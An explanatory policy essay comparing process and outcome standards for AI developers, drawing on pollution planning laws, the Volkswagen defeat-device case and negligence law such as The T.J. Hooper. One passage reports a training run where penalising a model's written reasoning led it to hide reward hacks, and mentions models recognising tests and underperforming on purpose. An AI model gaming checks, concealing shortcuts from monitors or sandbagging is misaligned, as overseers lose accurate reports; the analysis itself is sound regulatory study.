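# Process standards and outcome standards for AI developers under competition

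## Process standards and outcome standards

Laws, professional codes and companies' own policies can place duties on AI developers, and these duties take two basic forms. A process standard requires the developer to carry out stated steps, such as testing, review, documentation or reporting, whatever the result. An outcome standard requires the developer to achieve a result, such as keeping a risk below a set level or avoiding a harm, and leaves the steps to the developer. *Performance-Based Regulation* (Coglianese, Nash and Olmstead, 2003) traces outcome standards back to the Code of Hammurabi, the Babylonian laws that required a builder to make the walls of a house solid but let the builder choose how.

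Most of the current debate concerns frontier developers, the companies that train the most capable general-purpose AI models. Each law or policy defines this group differently. Suppose one of these companies is about to release a model that could help someone break into a bank's network. The developer does not want this to happen, but people who defend networks will pay for the same ability to find weaknesses, so removing it altogether would be costly.

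### Four ways to write the duty

A legislator who wanted to deal with this danger could choose among at least four wordings:

1. The developer must run a named hacking test on the model for two weeks before release.
2. The developer must write a plan for managing the risk of network intrusion, and must follow it.
3. The developer must keep successful misuse below a measured rate, say one success in every thousand attempts by skilled testers.
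4. The developer must pay for any break-in that the model helps to bring about.

The two-week test is a clear example of a process standard. An inspector can confirm compliance from the logs. A developer that runs the test for the full two weeks has complied, even if the model got into every practice network, and may release the model unless another rule attaches a consequence to a bad result.

The duty to plan is also a process standard, though a looser one. Under this approach, which Coglianese and Lazer (2003) call management-based regulation, each firm must write and follow its own risk plan. Regulators typically want the plan to identify hazards, set out steps to reduce them, and provide for monitoring, staff training and evaluation of the plan itself. In the bank example, the developer might decide to screen users' requests, reserve the strongest hacking abilities for known customers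 and retest the model after every update. AI companies call their version of the plan a safety framework, and it sets out how the developer assesses and reduces severe risks from its models. If the plan meets the legal criteria and the developer follows it, the developer has broken no duty even if a thief still robs the bank. Some laws of this type require firms to write a plan without requiring them to carry it out.

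A limit on the misuse rate is a performance standard, which is an outcome standard checked by measurement, usually before a product goes on sale. The developer may meet the limit by filtering requests, retraining the model or restricting access, and the regulator looks only at the measured rate. The limit caps the residual risk, the risk that remains after all safeguards are in place. Payment for break-ins is also an outcome standard, but nobody checks the outcome until a bank has lost money.

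The National Academies' *Conceptual Framework for Regulatory Design*, part of a 2018 study of safety rules in high-hazard industries, separates rules about means from rules about ends, and rules aimed at one contributor to a problem ("micro") from rules aimed at the problem itself ("macro"). Under this scheme, the two-week test is micro-means, the plan is macro-means, the misuse rate is micro-ends and the payment duty is macro-ends. The labels are awkward but useful because, as the study's committee noted, some professionals say "performance-based" when they mean a required management programme, which is a duty about means. *Regulatory Markets for AI Safety* (2020) uses plainer terms, also calling performance-based rules "outcomes-based" and management-based rules "process-oriented".

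### Tests before release and payment after harm

A performance standard can stop a dangerous release, because the check comes before anyone gets hurt. However, the regulator has to measure a proxy, such as a tester's successes in a laboratory instead of the break-ins the bank cares about. Coglianese, Nash and Olmstead describe this as the distance between a rule's target and its ultimate objective. If the objective is to prevent injuries from aeroplane crashes, a rule can require that directly, or it can require something further removed, such as engines that reach cruising altitude quickly.

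They also distinguish performance that inspectors can measure from performance that they can only predict. A monitor in a chimney records actual emissions all day, but inspectors have to use a computer simulation to predict a nuclear plant's safety because they can't wait for enough meltdowns to measure it. Their article summarises a workshop of officials and scholars, one of whom worried about "legitimate self-delusion" among firms that build the models predicting their own safety. A hacking test seems closer to the simulation, because testers stand in for the criminals and a practice network stands in for the bank's.

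A rule such as "the model must pass this evaluation" therefore lies between process and outcome. It sets a pass mark and lets the developer choose how to reach it, and for that reason the National Academies class a duty to ensure that a component "passes a test for shock resistance" as a rule about ends. But the result is a score, which depends on a procedure that somebody has specified. The more closely the rule-maker specifies that procedure (which test, which tools, how many attempts), the less the developer has to achieve beyond doing well at it. Coglianese, Nash and Olmstead make a similar point about nuclear safety targets that tie operators to one prescribed modelling method, and they treat the two kinds of standard as ends of a spectrum. The most workable line is probably the pass mark, so that a duty to run the evaluation is a process standard and a duty to pass it is an outcome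 standard, but only for the outcome that the evaluation measures.

Liability after harm needs no proxy for harm, because the court deals with an actual break-in. It can also change behaviour beforehand. The National Academies give the example of wet-floor signs, which cleaners put out in large part because a fall could lead to a payout. Liability deters less when firms don't believe they will have an accident, when the gains from misconduct exceed the eventual penalty, or when bankruptcy limits what anyone can collect. In a hypothetical case, a release carries a 1% chance of break-ins that would cost banks $50 billion. The expected loss is $500 million, so a $200 million precaution that removed the risk would be worth buying. But if the developer could pay only $10 billion before going bankrupt, its own expected bill would be $100 million, and the precaution would cost it more than it saved.

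Courts can also impose liability on two different grounds. One is negligence, which means causing harm by breaching the duty of care, the legal duty to take reasonable precautions against harming others. The injured party normally has to show that the defendant breached this duty and that the breach caused the damage. A bank suing a developer for negligence would therefore have to argue about the developer's testing and safeguards. The claim requires harm, but the court decides it by looking at the developer's conduct, so negligence works much like a process standard.

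Under strict liability, a defendant is liable for the harm it caused, however careful it was. The bank would still have to prove that the model contributed to the break-in, but the developer could not defend itself by showing that it had tested the model diligently for two weeks. Only strict liability matches the fourth wording above, the duty to pay for any break-in.

Regulators also tend to enforce outcome duties less strictly than the rules are written. *Regulating autonomous and agentic AI* (Reed, Austria and colleagues, 2026) examines data protection law and British financial regulation, where a firm must achieve stated outcomes and the reason for a failure is, in theory, irrelevant. The Dutch data protection authority applied this standard strictly to the country's tax authority, whose automated scoring system had marked thousands of benefit applicants from certain minorities as suspected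 fraudsters. It rejected the tax authority's argument that no human had decided to discriminate. But regulators also publish guidance on how to comply, and many are more lenient with firms that followed it. They also find it hard to justify heavy penalties for isolated failures, because even good internal controls only reduce risk. Reed and colleagues describe the resulting standard as "due diligence", which is stricter than reasonable care but less strict than an absolute obligation. A legislature can write similar leniency into law through a safe harbour, a rule that protects a company from liability if it followed specified procedures.

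### Specific and general wording

Process standards and outcome standards can each be specific or general. *From Principles to Rules* (Schuett, Anderljung and colleagues, 2024) contrasts rules, which prescribe or prohibit a specific behaviour, with principles, which state an aim and leave firms to interpret it. For example, a speed limit of 70 miles per hour is a rule, while "drive at a reasonable speed" is a principle. For frontier AI, the paper gives "before releasing a frontier AI system, it must be evaluated for dangerous model capabilities" as a possible rule and "frontier AI systems should be safe and secure" as a possible principle.

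Those two AI examples happen to pair a specific process with a general outcome, and it is easy to conclude that the pairs always go together. Schuett and colleagues report that some scholars do treat "outcome-based", "management-based" and "principle-based" as largely synonymous, while others see differences of substance. The bank example supports the second group, because all four combinations are possible:

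| | Specific wording | General wording |
|---|---|---|
| Process standard | Run the named hacking test for two weeks | Test the model adequately before release |
| Outcome standard | Keep successful misuse below one attempt in a thousand | Do not make bank break-ins materially easier |

In an example from railway law, Coglianese, Nash and Olmstead compare a duty to keep trackside plants from becoming a fire hazard or obstructing visibility with a duty to keep them at least three feet from the track. The duties differ only in precision, since both specify the state of the vegetation and let the railway choose the method, such as shears or weedkiller.

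Specific wording gives firms more certainty than general wording and is cheaper to enforce, because the regulator doesn't have to judge each case. But it becomes outdated sooner and encourages box-ticking. Schuett and colleagues recommend starting with general principles for most frontier AI duties, under close supervision, and moving towards specific rules as knowledge improves. Their advice leaves open whether the principles should govern the developer's steps or its results.

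### When each kind of standard fits

The best-known test for choosing a type of standard comes from Coglianese and Lazer. They assume that a firm can usually work out how to reduce a harm more cheaply than the government can, but lacks enough reason to do so or to share what it knows. The regulator must therefore use the firm's knowledge without relying on its motives. How it should do this depends on whether the firms are alike and whether the government can measure the results.

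When firms are alike and their technology is stable, the regulator can prescribe one technology or method that will suit nearly all of them. The National Academies' *Considerations for Choosing a Regulatory Design*, a later chapter of the 2018 study, gives the example of corrosion in steel pipelines. Engineers understand the cause, and a low-voltage current along the pipe prevents corrosion under a wide range of conditions. American and Canadian regulators require operators to install the equipment that supplies it. In a varied industry, the same approach would demand too much of some firms and too little of others, and it would give none of them a reason to look for a better method.

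The government can prescribe performance where it can measure results at reasonable cost. Firms then look for the cheapest way to comply, and the regulator does not need to know what it is. Coglianese and Lazer expect this to cost less than requiring a particular technology whenever the measurement is good. The approach fails without measurement because the regulator cannot tell which firms met the standard.

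When neither condition holds, Coglianese and Lazer see a strong case for requiring firms to plan. The regulator does not know the right method and cannot see the result, but it can make a firm look for hazards it might otherwise find unprofitable to study, and then hold the firm to its plan. They caution that the test assumes all else is equal, so planning duties may suit other situations too. They also caution that the benefits are not guaranteed, since a firm that does not share the public aim may write a thin plan or neglect a costly one. Pollution law provides some evidence on whether this happens.

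Coglianese and Crum (2025), in *Leashes, not guardrails*, apply this reasoning to AI and favor planning. Models differ in design, training data and use, and they keep changing, so neither a fixed design nor a uniform performance test will fit them all. The few frontier developers may resemble one another at a given moment, but their technology plainly does not meet the stability requirement. Legislators have mostly chosen the same approach. *Regulatory Markets* (2023) places Western AI regulation in the management-based category "almost across the board", and Reed and colleagues call the EU AI Act a clear example of process regulation.

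The argument is stronger for AI as a whole than for any single danger. Coglianese and Crum themselves accept that an AI-assisted braking system could face the ordinary test for brakes, and say only that such tests will be harder to apply to general-purpose models. Helping someone break into a bank's network is a broader task than braking, but narrower than everything a general-purpose model can do. The National Academies observe that regulators nearly always split a problem into parts and may give each part a different kind of rule. Pipeline operators, for instance, must install anti-corrosion equipment, keep pressure below a calculated limit and write their own programmes to prevent damage by excavators. An AI law could likewise set a measurable limit on help with network intrusion and require developers to write plans for dangers that nobody yet knows how to measure.

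### Checking and competition

In practice, duties set by pollution laws, court judgments and company safety frameworks differ in what they require, who can check compliance, and whether they hold when rivals move faster or take fewer precautions.

Who can check compliance depends heavily on what the standard requires. Anyone with access to the logs can verify that a developer tested for two weeks, but judging whether a risk plan is good takes expertise that a regulator may not have. One remedy is an independent audit, in which a body that the developer does not control checks the developer's compliance or safety claims. Access to evidence matters as much as expertise, because the developer produces most of the evidence and may have reasons to produce little. Reed and colleagues point out that a firm that monitors its systems closely creates proof of what it knew and when it should have stepped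 in, while a firm that monitors little can plead ignorance.

Competition creates a problem separate from measurement. Suppose two developers are each deciding whether to run the two-week test. If both run it, neither gains a lead, and both are less likely to face the public anger and loss of customers that would follow a bank robbery. If only one runs it, the other reaches customers two weeks earlier. Each may therefore find it profitable to skip the test whatever the other does, but if both skip it, neither gains a lead and both face a greater risk. This is a collective action problem, in which all would be better off if all took a precaution, but each gains by skipping it. An enforced law that binds both developers can remove the advantage of skipping the test. A developer acting alone has no assurance that its rival will run the test, so it may protect itself with a competitor-contingent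 commitment, a promise that applies only if rivals behave in a stated way.

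## Pollution planning and diesel tests: how each kind of standard worked

The Massachusetts Toxics Use Reduction Act of 1989 is close to a pure process standard. It requires factories to write a proper plan for using fewer toxic chemicals, but not to carry it out. A limit on diesel emissions is an outcome standard. Firms have been subject to both for decades, so there is some evidence of how they responded.

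### The duty to plan

The Massachusetts law covers industrial facilities that use large quantities of chemicals on a state list, as Massey notes in *Program Assessment at the 20 Year Mark* (2011). According to Coglianese and Lazer, such a facility must analyse which toxic chemicals it uses and how they flow through the plant. It must then evaluate technologies, procedures and training that might reduce its use of these chemicals, considering engineering and cost. A planner authorised by the state certifies the plan, and the facility submits a planning report to the state's environmental agency.

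State regulations set a loose standard for the plan, requiring "a good faith and reasonable effort" to identify and evaluate the options. The plan also stays confidential, so neighbours cannot read it and ask why the firm has not acted on it.

*Toxics Use Reduction Act (TURA)*, a guide from the state's Toxics Use Reduction Institute, describes a separate office with no regulatory powers that gives manufacturers free, confidential advice on site. The institute trains companies' staff, awards grants and sponsors research into safer materials.

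### Why planning alone might work

Coglianese and Lazer use a small model of the firm's choice to explain why a rule might make a firm write a plan but let the firm ignore it. Let *C* be the cost of planning and *M* the firm's gain from carrying out whatever the plan recommends. The firm does not know *M* until it has planned, so it must start with an expected value, *E(M)*. Without a requirement to plan, it will plan only if *E(M)* is greater than *C*. Once it has planned, it has already spent *C*, so it will carry out the plan if *M* is greater than zero.

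In their example, a firm sees a 10% chance that planning will uncover a process that saves $1 million, and a 90% chance that it will uncover nothing worth doing. The expected saving, *E(M)*, is therefore $100,000. If planning costs $150,000, the firm will not plan voluntarily, but it will plan if it expects to pay more than $50,000 in penalties for refusing. If the firm then finds the cheaper process, it will install it without a further order because doing so is profitable.

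With the same numbers, for every firm that finds the saving, about nine others spend $150,000 each and change nothing. Ten firms would spend $1.5 million to find $1 million in savings, so the law would be worthwhile only if the public valued the reduction in pollution at more than $500,000.

Massachusetts could also have required firms to carry out their plans, but that would have given them a reason to avoid finding costly measures. Coglianese and Lazer add to their example a 10% chance that planning will reveal a measure that helps only the public, and that the state will force the firm to spend $2 million on it. *E(M)* then drops from a gain of $100,000 to a loss of $100,000. The firm would now prefer not to look, and if the law makes it look, it has a reason to leave the expensive measure out of the plan. Requiring only a plan avoids this problem, but the state gives up every measure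 that would cost the firm more than it saves.

This is a reasonable exchange where public and private interests overlap. They often do with toxic chemicals, because a factory that wastes less material also buys less of it. Coglianese and Lazer cite a survey in which about 80% of facilities reported carrying out at least some of the projects they had identified. But they think the most common case is one where firms lack enough reason to either plan or act, and the regulator has to enforce both.

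### What happened to the pollution

Massachusetts reported that between 1990 and 1999 its firms' use of toxic chemicals fell by 41% and their toxic emissions fell by 87%. The state gave its planning law at least part of the credit. But Coglianese and Lazer point out that many other New England states without a comparable law also did better than the national average. Industry in the region may have been shrinking or modernising anyway.

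Bennear (2007), in *Are management-based regulations effective?*, made a more useful comparison. Fourteen states adopted planning laws for toxic chemicals in the 1990s, and she compared them with the other states as a natural experiment. Her data covered just over 31,000 manufacturing plants, which report their releases to a federal register called the Toxics Release Inventory. She compared changes over time, which matters because releases were falling in many places. If plants under a planning law cut their releases from 100 tons to 60 while plants elsewhere went from 100 to 75, she would attribute 15 tons of the reduction to the law, not 40.

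Plants under planning laws reduced their total releases by more than other plants did. They were also more likely to use source reduction, which means creating less of the pollutant instead of capturing it afterwards. The laws directed firms to look for this kind of change, so the result is evidence that firms did not treat planning purely as paperwork.

Some of the finding's limits come from the register. A plant has to report a chemical only if it handles more than a threshold amount, so a plant that drops just below the threshold appears to release none of it. EPA's *Regulating Pollution Through Information Disclosure*, a progress report on research at Harvard that included Bennear's study, summarises a companion paper on this effect in Massachusetts. Up to 40% of the decline in the state's reported releases may have come from the thresholds. Removing the full 40% would reduce the state's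 87% decline to about 52%. Bennear did examine whether plants under planning laws reported fewer chemicals, which could be a sign of this effect.

Plants also report their own releases. *The Impact of Quasi-Regulatory Mechanisms on Polluting Behavior*, a working paper on state pollution-prevention programmes, notes that closer monitoring could raise or lower reported releases, depending on whether regulators can verify the reports. A pound of one chemical can do far more damage than a pound of another, so a fall in total pounds does not necessarily mean less illness.

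It is also uncertain how much the planning requirement itself reduced pollution. States chose whether to pass these laws, and the ones that did may also have had stricter inspectors or more worried residents. Massachusetts combined compulsory planning with free advice, training and a reporting requirement, any of which might have helped. Comparing states with and without planning laws also doesn't show whether a limit on emissions would have worked better. The evidence best supports the conclusion that a package built around compulsory planning reduced reported pollution, in an industry where some of the reductions paid for themselves.

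### The diesel limit and the diesel test

Diesel engines produce nitrogen oxides, which help to form harmful ozone. American law limits how much of them a car may emit. Coglianese's essay *What Volkswagen Reveals about the Limits of Performance-Based Regulation* (The Regulatory Review, 2015) explains that a car maker can meet this kind of limit by adjusting the fuel mixture, making the car lighter, fitting a pollution-control device or combining several methods. The regulator checks the result in a laboratory.

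Regulators fix the conditions of an emissions test, such as the pattern of speeds and the temperature, to make the results comparable, and they publish those conditions. An independent laboratory can then repeat the test, but a car's software can also recognise it. The computers in Volkswagen's diesel cars detected when a car was being tested and kept the pollution controls working. On the road, they switched the engine to a mode that favoured power and fuel economy.

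The company had a commercial reason for doing this. AEI, an American think tank, describes two practical ways to control nitrogen oxides in a diesel engine. One sprays a mixture of urea and water into the exhaust, which requires a tank, a pump and a delivery system. The other traps the nitrogen oxides and periodically burns them off with extra diesel fuel, which reduces fuel economy and performance. A manufacturer that switched the controls off outside the laboratory could therefore sell a car that was cleaner in tests and better to drive than an honest rival's.

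Volkswagen's diesel cars met the emissions limit in the laboratory but emitted more than 40 times the permitted level on the road, according to Coglianese and Nash in *The Challenges of Performance-Based Regulation*. The deception lasted nearly seven years and ended in a $14.7 billion judgment against the company. Regulators discovered it only because a small non-profit group paid a university researcher to test two Volkswagens on the road.

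The rules expressly banned "defeat devices", equipment that reduces the effectiveness of pollution controls outside the test, so Volkswagen was not exploiting a gap in the law. Its legal duty covered driving on the road, but the routine check didn't measure emissions there.

Regulators had seen the problem before. In the 1990s, makers of heavy truck engines had to pass a laboratory test that measured emissions at more than a dozen combinations of speed and torque and averaged the results. The engines passed, but after some time on the open road, their computers changed the fuel mix and emissions rose. Coglianese and Nash put the excess at more than a million tons of nitrogen oxides, and report that it may have contributed to more than 4,100 early deaths. The Environmental Protection Agency sued the leading manufacturers in 1998. The manufacturers disputed the claim that they had installed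 defeat devices, but settled for $83 million, or less than $83 per excess ton.

The truck case is more worrying than Volkswagen's for a standard under competition. Volkswagen's conduct might reflect the culture of one company, but in the truck case the agency accused most of the leading firms in a market at once. An engine maker that kept its emissions low on the motorway would have had to sell a less responsive engine against rivals that had passed the same test, and customers and regulators could not have told from the test which engines were cleaner on the road.

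A test can also fail without any cheating if it measures only part of the safety that the regulator wants. When American manufacturers first designed airbags to meet a safety standard, the required crash test used dummies the size of an average adult man. The airbags passed, but they inflated with a force suited to that body and killed a number of children and smaller adults in otherwise minor accidents. Regulators have since added dummies of other sizes.

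Coglianese and Nash conclude that performance-based rules "can only be as effective as the tests that regulators devise". They want regulators to work out in advance how firms might respond to a test, and to keep searching for evasion after the product is on sale. ICCT's *VW defeat devices*, from a research group on clean transport, likewise calls for enforcement testing outside the official approval procedure, which means testing cars in conditions the manufacturer could not have known beforehand. Such testing costs more than a fixed laboratory test and gives results that are harder to compare, but the fixed test was easy to defeat because it used the same known conditions every time, which also kept it cheaper and its results comparable.

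### A penalty on written reasoning

AI training can produce a similar gap between a measurement and the behaviour it is meant to measure, even when nobody intends to cheat. Many models write out their reasoning before they answer, and developers read this text for signs of problems such as reward hacking, in which a model finds a shortcut to a high score instead of doing the task properly. For example, a model asked to repair a program might write code that passes the automatic checks but leaves the fault in place.

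*Developing Gemini 4 Argon responsibly and safely* (Dragan and Popa, 2026) describes a training run in which Google accidentally applied a penalty for shortcuts to the model's written reasoning. Cheng (2026), in *Vincent Cheng's Shortform* on LessWrong, quotes the details from Google's *Gemini 4 Argon Safety & Security Report* (2026). The run was small and was not part of any model that Google released. During training, the frequency of words associated with hacking fell by 61%. Anyone judging the model by those words would have seen a large improvement.

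But features associated with hacking became 26% more common in the model's solutions, and the share of hacks that the model didn't mention rose from 11.2% to 36.4%. If hacks increased at the same rate as those features, then for every 100 hacks at the start there were 126 at the end, and unmentioned hacks rose from about 11 to about 46. In a comparable run after Google had removed the reasoning from view, the model's mentions of hacking stayed roughly constant. This supports the view that the penalty caused the model to mention hacking less.

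The parallel with diesel is useful but imperfect, because Volkswagen's engineers knew the emissions limit and wrote software to evade it, whereas Google made a mistake and then published the result. Training favoured answers that avoided the penalty, and leaving out the shortcut was one way to avoid it, so the model needed no plan to deceive anyone. This makes the regulator's problem harder in one respect, because a ban on defeat devices gives investigators something to look for, such as a piece of code or an incriminating email, while a developer that trained a model against the regulator's measure might produce the same gap without knowing it.

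Google's report also has a section on "evaluation awareness and deliberate underperformance", the possibility that a model recognises a test and does worse on purpose. A programmer had to program the car to detect a test, but a model trained on many texts about AI testing may be able to recognise one without being programmed to.

### Planning duties for AI

Coglianese and Crum draw on this history to argue that AI suits management-based regulation. They call a planning duty a "leash" because it gives developers room to move but requires someone to oversee them. Besides a plan, a law might require outside audits and adversarial testing, in which people try to make the system misbehave.

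Coglianese and Crum use the example of a 2018 crash in Arizona, in which a self-driving test car killed a woman crossing the road at night. The car's software detected her 5.6 seconds before the impact but failed to classify her consistently, and the human driver was distracted. They suggest that a regulator or auditor who had reviewed the company's plan might have asked for more testing at night. That is plausible, though the missing test is easier to identify after the accident.

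They cite Bennear's study as evidence that planning duties can reduce risk. The study applies well to AI in one respect, because the plants, like AI systems, were too varied for a single prescribed method.

The incentives carry over less well to AI. Some safety work pays for itself, since customers don't want a coding assistant that fakes its repairs. But a plan that recommends delaying a release or withholding a profitable ability resembles the $2 million measure in the earlier example, and the cost is higher if a rival will take the customers. A law on the Massachusetts model would probably get developers to fix faults that also annoy their users, but would leave expensive precautions to their goodwill. To secure those precautions, the law would have to require developers to carry out their plans, and someone would have to check that developers hadn't written the plans to avoid finding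 anything costly.

Food safety shows how hard it can be to check a plan. American meat and poultry plants must identify where contamination could occur, set limits at each point and follow the resulting plan. When the Department of Agriculture reviewed 47 plants in depth in 2000 and 2001, it found significant violations in 44, and 42 of those had incomplete hazard analyses. Coglianese and Lazer report that the department's inspectors, who were present in every plant, could judge whether a plant was following its plan but lacked the expertise to judge the plan itself. Even so, *Salmonella* in the sampled meat fell by roughly 10% to 60%, depending on the product. Other changes may have contributed, but poor compliance with a planning requirement evidently does not rule out some benefit.

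Coglianese and Crum warn that without continuing oversight, firms may "go through the motions", and they want auditors to have access to information about how a system was trained and how it operates. With only a few frontier developers to watch, a regulator could study each plan closely, but it would still need people who understood the models about as well as the developers did.

The diesel cases strengthen their argument against relying on a uniform test, since a fixed test encourages firms to design for it. But a plan has the same problem, because the developer will usually support it with test results. If the developer also chooses the tests, it has more freedom than Volkswagen had. One advantage of the diesel limit was that it was numerical, so the researcher who tested the two cars could show that they broke the law. Had the law required only a plan for reducing emissions, the same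 measurements would have shown that the cars were dirty, but not that Volkswagen had breached any duty.

The larger difficulty is that pollution is routine. Factories release chemicals every year, and Bennear could compare thousands of factories because each reported its releases. Coglianese, Nash and Olmstead noted that safety against rare disasters has to be predicted instead of measured. A regulator could therefore enforce a planning duty for years without finding out whether it worked.

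Suppose that five developers each have a 1% chance per year of causing a catastrophe, and that a planning law would cut this to 0.5%. Over ten years, the chance of seeing no catastrophe at all would be about 61% without the law and 78% with it. The most likely record is a blank one in both cases. A blank decade would therefore say very little about whether the law had halved the risk or done nothing, and one catastrophe would not prove that it had failed. (Tests before release run into a related problem, because it takes a great many trials to prove a very low failure rate.)

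The regulation of chemical accidents is probably the closest precedent. In 1992, the Occupational Safety and Health Administration began requiring firms to analyse what could go wrong in their chemical processes, write operating procedures and audit their own compliance every three years. Coglianese and Lazer report that damage claims in the industry fell by 40% between 1987 and 1997, but half of that period came before the rule. The rule covers more than 25,000 facilities, which have enough ordinary accidents to show a trend. Data from a handful of AI developers would show a trend much less clearly, at least for the worst harms.

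Smaller failures are a more promising source of evidence. Coglianese and Crum propose compulsory reporting of AI incidents to a central body, citing the system that lets people anonymously report dangerous behaviour by pilots. With enough reports, researchers could compare developers before and after a change in the law, much as Bennear compared factories. They could draw conclusions about catastrophes only to the extent that the same weaknesses cause both small and large failures. The comparison would also depend on developers not training their models against the signs that reveal incidents. Dragan and Popa give this reason for Google's practice of not penalising what a model writes in its reasoning.

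## The T.J. Hooper: whether industry practice sets the duty of care

Planning laws let the firm choose most of its precautions. In a negligence case, a court reviews those choices after someone has been harmed, and the firm often argues that it did what its competitors were doing. The best-known American ruling on this defence is *The T.J. Hooper* (1932), a tugboat case decided by the Second Circuit, the federal appeals court that covers New York.

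### Two barges and a weather report

In March 1928, the tugs *Montrose* and *Hooper* were towing coal barges from Norfolk, Virginia, to New York. Around midnight on 8 March, in fair weather, they passed the Delaware Breakwater, where they could have sheltered. The next morning the wind rose to a gale, and the last barge in each tow began to leak. Both barges sank off the New Jersey coast, though their crews survived.

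The weather bureau at Arlington broadcast a forecast by radio every morning and evening. The morning forecast before the storm mentioned increasing winds. The master of another northbound tow learned of it, saw his barometer falling and put in at the Breakwater, and three other tows followed him. The evening forecast was worse, with winds "becoming fresh to strong", but the *Montrose* and the *Hooper* did not receive it. Their masters had their own radio sets on board, but these were "partly a toy" and did not work. The tugs' owner had neither supplied nor checked the sets. The master of the *Montrose* testified that he would have taken shelter if he had received such a report.

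The barges were also in poor condition. Burst tubes disabled the pumps on one, and loose coal clogged them on the other. The trial judge therefore held the tugs and the barges jointly liable for the lost cargo, and made each tug pay half the loss of its barge. The tug owner appealed, and the outcome depended on whether a tug without a working radio was unfit for the voyage when few companies supplied radios.

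### Hand's ruling on custom

Only one line of coastal tugs equipped its vessels with radios. Judge Learned Hand's opinion accepted that common practice is usually a good guide to reasonable care, but denied that it is ever the measure, because "a whole calling may have unduly lagged" in adopting new devices. Courts must decide what care requires, he wrote, and some precautions are so important that a firm has no excuse for omitting them even if every other firm does. A suitable radio was cheap and reasonably reliable, and a tug pulling heavy barges strung out over half a mile could not manoeuvre well in a storm. The court upheld the judgment against the tug owner.

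This passage arguably went further than the case required. Hand added that "there was no custom at all" about radios, since some tugs had them and some did not. He wrote that a court could then say that the owners who thought radios necessary were right and the others "too slack". *Catastrophic Liability* (Kierans, Rittichier and colleagues, 2025) describes going without a radio as common practice at the time, but the Second Circuit treated the industry as divided. The facts therefore support a fairly narrow rule, that a precaution taken by some firms can be evidence against those that skipped it. Later courts have nonetheless adopted the passage's broader rule. In 2002, for instance, another federal appeals court cited the case for the point that an entire industry may be negligent, so custom is only some evidence of what is reasonable.

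A federal statute on ships' radios did not affect the result because it covered transmitters for calling for help, not receivers for getting news. By the same reasoning, an AI developer that filed every report the law requires could still be negligent in its testing.

Under the narrow rule, a robbed bank could point to one developer that ran a two-week hacking test before release and ask why the defendant had not. Choi (2024), in *Negligence Liability for AI Developers*, agrees that following industry standards is no defence if the whole industry lags, but would not expect a reasonable developer to use cutting-edge research before it is well established in practice. A developer would therefore probably have no duty to run a test that a rival invented last month, but would find it much harder to excuse skipping one that several rivals had run for a year.

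### The Hand formula

*The T.J. Hooper* gave no general method for identifying the precautions an industry ought to have taken. Hand (1947) supplied one fifteen years later in *United States v. Carroll Towing Co*. In January 1944, a group of barges broke loose in New York harbour after a tug's crew had adjusted some mooring lines. One of them, the *Anna C*, struck a tanker's propeller and sank with a cargo of flour. Nearby tugs had pumps that could have kept her afloat, but nobody knew she was leaking because the bargee, the man in charge of her, had been away for 21 hours. The court had to decide whether her owner was partly at fault.

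Hand wrote that the owner's duty depends on the probability of an accident (*P*), the size of the resulting loss (*L*) and the burden of adequate precautions (*B*). The owner is liable for omitting a precaution if

*B* < *P* × *L*.

A barge is more likely to break loose in a storm or a crowded harbour, so its owner must take more care in those conditions. In this case, wartime traffic kept moving the barges around, and the court held that the owner should have had someone aboard during working hours. The owner bore a third of the loss from the sinking.

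Most precautions reduce a risk without removing it, so the useful comparison is between a precaution's cost and the expected loss it prevents. Suppose a developer could test a model for two more weeks at a cost of $20 million, and the testing would cut the chance of a $5 billion harm from 2% to 1%. That would reduce the expected loss by $50 million, which is more than the testing costs. The developer therefore has a duty to do the testing even if every rival skips it, because the rivals' choices affect neither the cost of the testing nor the harm it prevents.

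A developer might argue that competition increases *B*. Suppose the two-week delay would also send $40 million of sales to a faster rival. The developer could put the burden at $60 million and argue that the testing was not worthwhile. But most of that $40 million is not a cost to society, because the customers get a model from someone else. A court comparing social costs would leave most of it out, while a court asking what a prudent business would do might include it. Choi lists market conditions among the circumstances that might affect what care is reasonable, so a defendant could at least make the argument. If courts accepted it, a race would lower the duty of care even under Hand's formula, since each week of delay costs more when rivals move faster.

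### When experts dispute the probability

The court in *The T.J. Hooper* had unusually good evidence about the risk, because four other tows had decided to shelter from the same storm. An AI developer and a bank would have much less evidence. In the example, the testing is worth its cost only if it cuts the chance of harm by at least 0.4 percentage points, which is $20 million divided by $5 billion. If the developer's expert estimates a reduction of 0.1 points, the testing prevents an expected loss of only $5 million and the developer need not do it, but if the bank's expert estimates a full point, the developer was negligent. Catastrophes are too rare for past cases to show which expert is right.

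The dispute matters less when the precaution is cheap. If the same test cost $200,000, a reduction of 0.004 points would justify it, and both experts would have to recommend it. The radio was also cheap, so the court could easily fault the tug owner without calculating anything.

Legal scholars disagree about how uncertainty affects these cases. *Software as a Profession* (Choi, 2020) cites Marchant and Lindor, who expect the makers of self-driving software to lose the cost-benefit argument almost every time, because the improvement that might have prevented a particular accident will look cheap beside the injury. A jury that reasoned this way would compare the $20 million test with the whole $5 billion loss, although the developer faced only a small chance of that loss when it made its decision. Abraham and Rabin, whom Choi also cites, instead expect the systems to become so complex that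 it is increasingly unclear what a reasonable alternative design would be.

The bank would have to prove both that the developer should have run the test and that the test would have prevented the harm, usually with a probability above 50%. Testing that cuts a risk from 2% to 1% would prevent only half of the disasters, so a developer that skipped it could breach its duty and pay nothing, unless other evidence connected the omission to the harm. The bank might show, for example, that the skipped test included the attack that the thief used. In the tugboat case, testimony from the master of the *Montrose* helped to make this connection.

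### Malpractice and professional custom

Medicine has traditionally followed a different rule. Choi (2024), in *AI Malpractice*, explains that a jury in a malpractice case decides whether the doctor departed from the profession's customary practice, and may not ask whether that practice was reasonable. The parties normally have to establish the custom through expert witnesses. A doctor who follows a recognised minority school of thought meets the standard even if most doctors disapprove. Customary care can be stricter or looser than reasonable care, because a profession may expect more or less of its members than a jury would.

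Choi considers this deference justified under three conditions. The work must require considerable judgement because the science is uncertain, bad outcomes must be common even among competent practitioners, and the service must be vital to society. Even careful doctors lose patients, and even careful lawyers lose cases. If juries could freely second-guess them, the public might lose faith in services it cannot do without.

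Courts have not always deferred to professional custom, even in medicine. In *Helling v. Carey* (1974), a Washington court found ophthalmologists negligent for failing to test for glaucoma, although the profession did not routinely test patients under 40. Choi also cites the legal scholar Philip Peters, who argues that malpractice law is gradually moving from custom towards ordinary reasonable care. AI developers who sought the same deference would be asking for a rule that may be weakening even for doctors.

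### Whether AI developers are professionals

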